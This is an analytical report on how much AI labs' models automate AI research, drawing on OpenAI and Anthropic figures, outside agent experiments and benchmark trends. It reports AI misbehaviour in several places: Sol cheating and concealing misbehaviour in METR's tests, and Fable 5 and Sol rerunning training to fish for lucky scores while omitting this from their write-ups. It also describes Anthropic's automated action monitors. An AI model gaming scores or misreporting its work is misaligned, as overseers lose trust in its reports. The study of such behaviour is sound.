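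METR's 11-hour time horizon for Sol can't be compared directly with OpenAI's chart. METR used a fixed suite of software tasks, while the chart covers whatever OpenAI's researchers ask for in their daily work. Their requests are closer to the work that OpenAI makes claims about, but the chart groups tasks by length, so it can give only a rough time horizon.

OpenAI's method of measuring success adds more uncertainty. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks included 40 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 40 uncertain cases, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. METR also found that Sol cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, so the classifier could have mistaken disguised failures for successes.

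Outsiders can't resolve any of this. They can give OpenAI's public models their own research tasks, as several groups have done, but they can't see the company's internal requests, rerun the classifier or check a sample of its classifications.

### The November update

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, this time reporting how often agents succeeded on their own. This is more informative than a success rate that includes human help. Between March and October, the unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

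Even at the October success rates, agents would need a lot of human help on longer tasks. If a three-day task consisted of three separate days of work, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would complete all three unaided only about 4% of the time. A person who corrected its mistakes each evening could raise that rate a great deal, which is why "under human direction" is an important part of the intern's definition.

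The averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models. The average can therefore rise because researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents haven't improved. With equal numbers of these two tasks it would be 52%, and with four monitoring jobs for every coding job it would be 68%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning. The average can also understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

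OpenAI surveyed staff on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, the uplift is 1.3. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, and none of them had to give anything up.

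Infobae describes another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. The comparison closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defined as the equivalent of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The poll was tiny and measured preference rather than output, but the result suggests that OpenAI's models were near or past that threshold by the autumn.

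OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from, which bears more directly on whether AI builds its successors. For GPT-6 Astra, those working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a few employees, but they describe a specific contribution that OpenAI's usage figures can't show.

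Usage has grown much faster than measured progress. The Russian article reports that agent working time per researcher rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day. Infobae dates the increase from May. OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17% gap does not reliably measure acceleration, because the periods and methods differ, but it is far smaller than the growth in usage.

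### The March 2028 target

The intern was the first of two goals that OpenAI set in October 2025. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying in the livestream that the company would build one "and define what that means".

OpenAI has since described this system in different ways. Heaven reports that Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of systems that could work indefinitely. In September OpenAI wrote of a researcher that works "under human supervision" and claimed "strong progress" towards it. In November it added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". None of these statements specifies how long the tasks must be, how often the system must succeed or how much human help it may have.

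According to the November figures, the odds of an agent completing a four-to-eight-hour task unaided grew 3.6-fold in the seven months to October. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks on their own by March 2028. Two data points and a changing mix of tasks are a poor basis for a forecast 17 months ahead. Even if the forecast proved accurate, an agent that reliably finishes a day's assigned work would fall well short of Pachocki's research lab. It could still meet a definition that OpenAI writes in early 2028.

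## Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research Claude does

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on Claude's part in its research. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported the share of code that Claude writes, the growth in code per engineer, and the results of a staff survey and several tests. In September, the company added an index that rates how much of its research and development Claude does. The figures all describe work inside the company, and none measures how much faster its models are improving.

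### Code written and code merged

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and because the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

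A rough check supports this. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. People are probably not typing more code than they did then (one employee had written none for about five months), so Claude or other software must have written much of the remaining 20% too.

Anthropic measures the eightfold rise in code per engineer against 2021–2025 in the introduction and against 2024 in the main text. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025. If it averaged twice the earlier level in 2025, eight times the five-year average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. This discrepancy matters less than how much a line of code is worth.

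Anthropic accepts that the lines-of-code figure overstates the gain in productivity, but says its staff have little reason to inflate the count because it doesn't reward them for lines of code. Claude may still write longer code than a person would for the same job. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all agreed.

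The amount of code has grown elsewhere too. GitHub, where most of the world's developers store their software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026. That increase probably doesn't mean that developers were producing 14 times as much useful software.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Take again the researcher who spends 40% of her time on code and now codes eight times as fast. If every project needs a fixed amount of coding and of everything else, her uplift depends only on the share of time that goes to coding (p) and the speed-up (s):

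$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s} = \frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/8} \approx 1.54$$

Coding took 40% of her time, so even infinitely fast coding would make her only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of her work would take as long as before.

In the July note from METR, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone. He assumes that each line is as useful as before 2025 and no more long-winded. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

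The two results differ because the formula above assumes that coding is eight times as *fast*, whereas Anthropic observed eight times as *much* code. If every project needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, a researcher who codes eight times as fast finishes only 1.54 times as many projects, and so merges only 1.54 times as much code. She could merge eight times as much only if something else also changed.

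How much she gains therefore depends on how well extra code can replace other work. For instance, she might build five quick prototypes instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if one input can't replace the other and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function. The table assumes that coding took 40% of her time before AI, that AI helps only with coding, that she can divide her time as she likes, and that every line of code is useful.

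| Extra code can replace other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 3.2 times | 3.2 |
| Partly (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 2.3 |
| A little (elasticity 0.5) | 29 times | 2.2 |
| Not at all | Impossible | At most 1.67 |

Most of the table supports Kwa. The last row doesn't, but it also can't account for the rise in code that Anthropic reports. Kwa raises this limit himself, and a reader's comment on his note shows that if coding takes up half the time, code output could at most double.

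So at least one assumption behind the figure of 1.54 must be wrong for Anthropic. Extra code may replace some other work, or Claude may speed up the other work too, and either would raise the uplift. Alternatively, much of the new code may do little for research. If the true uplift were 1.54, Anthropic would be merging about 5.2 times as much code for the same amount of research.

Anthropic says its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such work benefits customers, but it probably did little to speed up the next model's development. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice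 as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

More code also creates new work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. If the researcher's ten-hour project now takes six hours of other work and half an hour of coding, an extra hour of review lowers her uplift from 1.54 to 1.33.

Even if AI doubled every researcher's productivity, limited computing power could keep progress from doubling. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore treats the acceleration of research labour separately from the speed of research.

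### An outside estimate from public code

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's codebase, but they can study the code of OpenAI's Codex, which is public. Epoch AI asked three frontier models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Other researchers can repeat this analysis, but it relies on AI estimates of human time and covers only one product.

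### The staff survey

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that access to Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work that staff do only because Claude makes it easy. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

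A fourfold gain would cut a ten-hour project to two and a half hours. If coding is 40% of the work, eliminating it would still leave six hours, which AI would have to cut by more than half. This is possible, since Claude also runs experiments and analyses results, but it means the respondents were claiming large gains beyond coding.

The estimates have also risen quickly. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic asked seven of its researchers about their productivity. Six gave numbers, which ranged from a 15% to a 100% gain, with a median of 25%. Better models can't explain all of the jump from 1.25x to 4x, because the two surveys differ in size and method.

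Redwood Research gives a much lower estimate of about 1.55 for all research labour and 1.75 for research engineering alone, which it calls a low-confidence guess. It also thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR could later also draw on staff polls from October 2026.

### How wrong self-reports can be

The best-known evidence against self-reports is a randomised trial METR ran in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers recorded their screens, reported how long the work took and estimated how much time AI had saved.

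With AI, tasks took 19% longer. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by a fifth believes the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The developer therefore overestimates the uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same size would lower Anthropic's median from 4 to 2.7, but the error may differ for other people, tools and tasks.

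The measured slowdown is out of date. The developers used tools from early 2025 on mature projects, averaging more than ten years old and over a million lines of code, where those tools were weakest. The study is still relevant because skilled developers who had just finished a task were wrong about whether AI had helped them. Anthropic cites METR's research on this point as one reason to discount its own survey.

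METR tried to measure the effect again as tools improved, but the method had become harder to use. In a February 2026 update, it reported that more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour and on tasks they had chosen themselves (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

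Both problems make AI look less useful than it is, because the people and tasks that benefit most drop out. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI makes 60 of them 1.2 times as fast and the other 40 three times as fast, for an overall speedup of about 1.6 times. If the developer submits only the first 60, the trial will measure a speedup of 1.2 times. So the original result can't be applied to 2026, and the follow-up doesn't cleanly replace it.

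Researchers can use records of ordinary work to estimate how much time AI saves, without making people work without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the analysis compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

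METR's *Notes* describes the method as a way to find an upper bound. The method covers only tasks people chose to do with Claude Code, and they tend to choose tasks that suit it. Some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand, so the calculation counts hours people never saved.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

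The company says the figure of 52 should not be read as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Many engineers have usually already worked on the efficiency of a large training run. Comparing models is more useful and shows a big improvement on one kind of task, in which someone else sets the goal and a computer can score each attempt within minutes.

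Research judgement is harder to score. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only what came before the detour and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

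Because Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong, it also tested 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of those cases. If a researcher met both kinds of moment equally often, and the 20% figure applied to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. A researcher who could tell which suggestions were better would benefit, but one who always followed Claude would do worse than without it.

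Anthropic also gave Claude agents a whole research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing power, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

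In everyday use, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without correction. The 76% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were rather than by length. Both companies used an AI model to judge success.

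### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published the index on 17 September 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic released it with other measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of an AI lab into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates each from 0 to 5. O\*NET is a database of American jobs that economists use to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose.

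The last column combines Anthropic's results for August, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with simple subtraction.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it | |
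| AL3 | Does large parts under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Does it all with little or no human involvement | None |

The AL4 share had been below 1% in February. If much of the work was already near the top of AL3, a modest improvement in ability could have moved enough of it into AL4 to produce such a large jump in six months.

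Anthropic's own models produced the figures by rating the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The scale is also imprecise enough that two careful people could easily disagree about whether Claude did "large parts" of a task or "most" of it. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

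If the rating model misclassifies one in ten tasks of each kind, a reported 26% would mean a true share of 20%. The February result is some reassurance, because a rater that often misclassified ordinary work as AI-led would have produced a figure above 1% that month. But this reasoning holds only if Anthropic rated both months the same way, and August probably had many more borderline cases.

The share can also rise without Claude taking over any work that people used to do. For example, AI might lead one of a lab's 100 tasks. If staff then give AI 34 new tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, it leads 35 of 134, or 26%, and people still do the other 99. Anthropic's account of exploratory tools and postponed clean-up suggests that some of the increase is of this kind.

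In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the same figures are consistent with very different speed-ups, depending mostly on how much time Claude saves on AL3 work. If Claude saves 80% of the human time on the 26% of work it leads, none on the 8% at the lowest levels, and 20% on the remaining 66%, which is AL3, researchers work about 1.5 times as fast. If it saves 60% on AL3 work instead, they work about 2.5 times as fast.

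Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Other software does much of the supervision. One automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The human supervision in the definition of AL4 is separate from this monitoring and comes from whoever set the task. The 26% figure doesn't measure how closely that person checks the result.

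Outsiders could test the index without seeing all of Anthropic's records. Ghaffary reports that the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. If these evaluators rated 400 randomly chosen pieces of work, they could estimate the AL4 share to within about four percentage points and see how often their ratings differed from Claude's.

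## Outside experiments that set AI agents to do AI research

Outsiders can also give a released model a research problem and judge what it produces. They choose the task, keep the records and pick the graders. Such experiments mainly test whether AI can do research without people, and they can't measure how fast a company is progressing.

Most of these tests use tasks that a computer can score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy, and it publishes every trace of their work. Agents often do well at these tasks, but someone has to define the score first, and in much research the hard part is deciding what would count as an answer.

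Some developers submit AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. They can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each of 20 papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

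### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their paper. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

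The team tested two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data changes harmlessly, and it should work before anyone knows the right answers.

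Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and full web access. The agents originally had five days. Both handed in drafts by then, but their own AI reviewer rated the drafts a "weak reject", so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
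|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of 11 collaborators asked beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

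The agents did much worse at deciding what to do next. The agent studying personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that signals from inside the model give no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original TabPFN paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

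The agents received plenty of criticism, but it didn't help much. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

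The agents also stopped early. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, even though they could check how much was left at any time and had instructions to use it. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These runs used OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that connects a model to its tools. To check whether OpenClaw had held Opus back, the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. Like Opus, Sol ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on Opus in one respect by finding a real dataset that had shifted over time or between settings, whereas Opus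 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

### How much two failures can establish

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of success on every question of this kind. It then fails twice in a row with probability (1 − p)². The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which two failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^2 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78$$

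Two failures alone can't rule out that the agent would succeed three times out of four. To bring the upper bound on its success rate below 10%, the team would need 29 failures and no successes. Each attempt would require an unpublished paper and days of an expert's time. The Sol run adds little to the count because it reused a question.

The two rejections are also consistent with the collaborators' median forecast, which gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If each paper had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time.

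The way the agents failed is stronger evidence than the count, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same mistakes appeared in two earlier pilot runs and in the Sol run. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The graders were not neutral, however. They knew AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The paper also discloses that some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews for others to check, along with the logs of the run whose original paper is now public.

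A much larger study found a similar weakness. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. People chose only the broad themes. In a blind comparison with human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

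At least some of those novelty and significance ratings came from language models reading the text. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark paper, warns that superficial novelty can mislead such judges and that their scores correlate poorly with whether an idea works. The large study's finding on rigour therefore needs particular caution. In that study, agents also often overlooked errors in their code and overstated negative results when reviewers saw only the manuscript, as the TabPFN agent did.

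### Epoch AI's test with an unseen training method

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training method, an open-ended problem with a numerical score (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither agent had internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a method that researchers had published too recently for either model to know about.

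The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Developers who train a model on code or mathematics by reinforcement learning usually give it a single number for each attempt, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO so that a model could also learn from written feedback, such as an error message that explains why a program failed.

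Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from practices that Epoch didn't accept. Epoch put the figure at 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and excluding that part. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 70, Sol would have raised it to 57 on the generous reading and 53 on the stricter one. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying existing methods.

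Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but Epoch found none. The model had repeatedly trained almost identical versions until one scored well by luck. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did the same kind of reruns and did not mention them in its write-up. Epoch excluded these gains for both models.

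In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat. Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The results may differ because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy a reviewer. METR (2026), which often caught Sol cheating on its software tasks, believes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. An agent's honesty in one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

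Before Epoch finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original method's results, so these models had trouble implementing a known idea, not only finding a new one.

Epoch's comparison is demanding because SDPO had already been found to work, and many of the ideas human researchers try do not. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have fallen well short. Without such a team for comparison, the 15% measures the gap to one successful paper, which may be larger than the gap to a typical researcher.

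### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents did far better in an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. The same model failed both shadow evaluations, so a difference in model can't explain the better results.

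For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw its score and started again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to close the gap between a model's starting score and the optimum on three to five benchmarks. A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70%, with 100% as the optimum, has closed half the gap. The agents' goal was to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

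The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned to exploit the scores.

The comparison with people is less convincing. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the researchers covered. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, while the agents could try again after every result. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, though some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

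The agents' figure is also the highest score from roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The difference in cost is easier to defend. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding GPUs, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, so five agents working throughout would have cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a researcher's idea. But people had already picked the problem and built the benchmarks, which takes the kind of judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations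 lacked.

### Why the tests may understate or overstate ability

Outside researchers usually test models that are behind the companies' best. Anthropic had released Opus 5 before Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Opus 4.8, and it may have had stronger internal models. The team could not properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied to the version Epoch used, Fable 5's poor result partly reflects Anthropic's policy.

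Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. In November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Those tasks differ from building a frontier model, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI research.

Outside experiments also have small budgets. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, which would use up a $3,000 budget in a day and a quarter. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. More money would probably not have saved the Opus papers, since those agents left more than half of their budget unspent, but it might have helped Sol. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with university partners, plans tests of up to about 21,000 GPU-hours per run, seven times what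 Epoch allowed each model.

Better software might also help. Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed by Kirgis and colleagues said that the software's limitations could explain a failure. A bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its working memory each time. The team doubts that this mattered much, because the two papers had similar flaws even though one run had more restarts. The Sol run, which used different software, also supports this view.

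A larger difference between these tests and company research is that the agents worked alone. A supervisor who looked at the TabPFN draft on the second day could have told the agent to use real data and try another approach. Agents that do the engineering and produce sensible first hypotheses could save a supervisor a lot of time, even if they never write an acceptable paper on their own.

Owen and Bye argue that misleading write-ups undercut this benefit, because people have to check everything. Whether they are right depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a researcher 40 hours by hand and an agent gets it right one time in five. If each check takes four hours, the researcher spends 20 hours per good result, half the time it takes by hand. If each check takes ten hours, that rises to 50 hours, and the researcher would do better without the agent.

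The tests can also overstate ability, because people did some of the hardest work before the agents started. The original authors wrote the questions for the shadow evaluations, and the TabPFN instructions explained why existing detectors fail and which features of the model a better detector might use. An AI building its successor alone would have to find such questions itself and decide which ones deserved months of computing time.

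People who expect rapid self-improvement can reply that it may not need this kind of open-ended research. The results of Chen and colleagues are the better guide if most progress comes from improving clear measures, such as training speed or the cost of running a model, while the shadow evaluations are more informative if progress depends on choosing good questions and abandoning bad approaches. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development involves each kind of work.

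## What public benchmark scores show about the pace of progress

To tell whether progress is speeding up, outsiders need comparable scores for many models over several years, because an experiment on one or two models can't show a trend. The best-known public series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from multiple benchmarks. If AI were greatly speeding up research, new models should eventually score well above the old trend.

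### How Epoch builds the index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to measure a long trend. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can track a longer trend because it links nearly 40 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

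If model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and model B scores 60% on the hard one, B ranks above A even though B never took the easy test. An even harder test taken by both B and C can then place model C on the same scale, although A and C have no test in common.

A statistical model estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

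$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and ten points near the top may not reflect as large a practical improvement as ten points lower down. Scores can also change after a model's release. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an older Epoch AI table, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1.

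### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 392 days later, scored 167. The rate of progress between them was

$$\frac{167 - 150}{392 / 365} \approx 15.8 \text{ points a year}$$

Epoch AI calculates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o-series reasoning models. An earlier Epoch estimate was 15 points a year since April 2024. Progress from GPT-5 to Astra was therefore slightly faster than the trend.

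Astra scored 1.7 points above Epoch's trend line, which is fitted to models released up to June 2026 and reaches 165.3 on the day of Astra's release. That puts Astra about six weeks ahead of the trend, but the difference is too small to mean much because the score is within the 90% prediction range of 162.0 to 170.8.

The choice of starting model matters more. Each model in this table had the highest score when it came out.

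| Starting model | Release date | ECI | Points a year up to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 15.8 |
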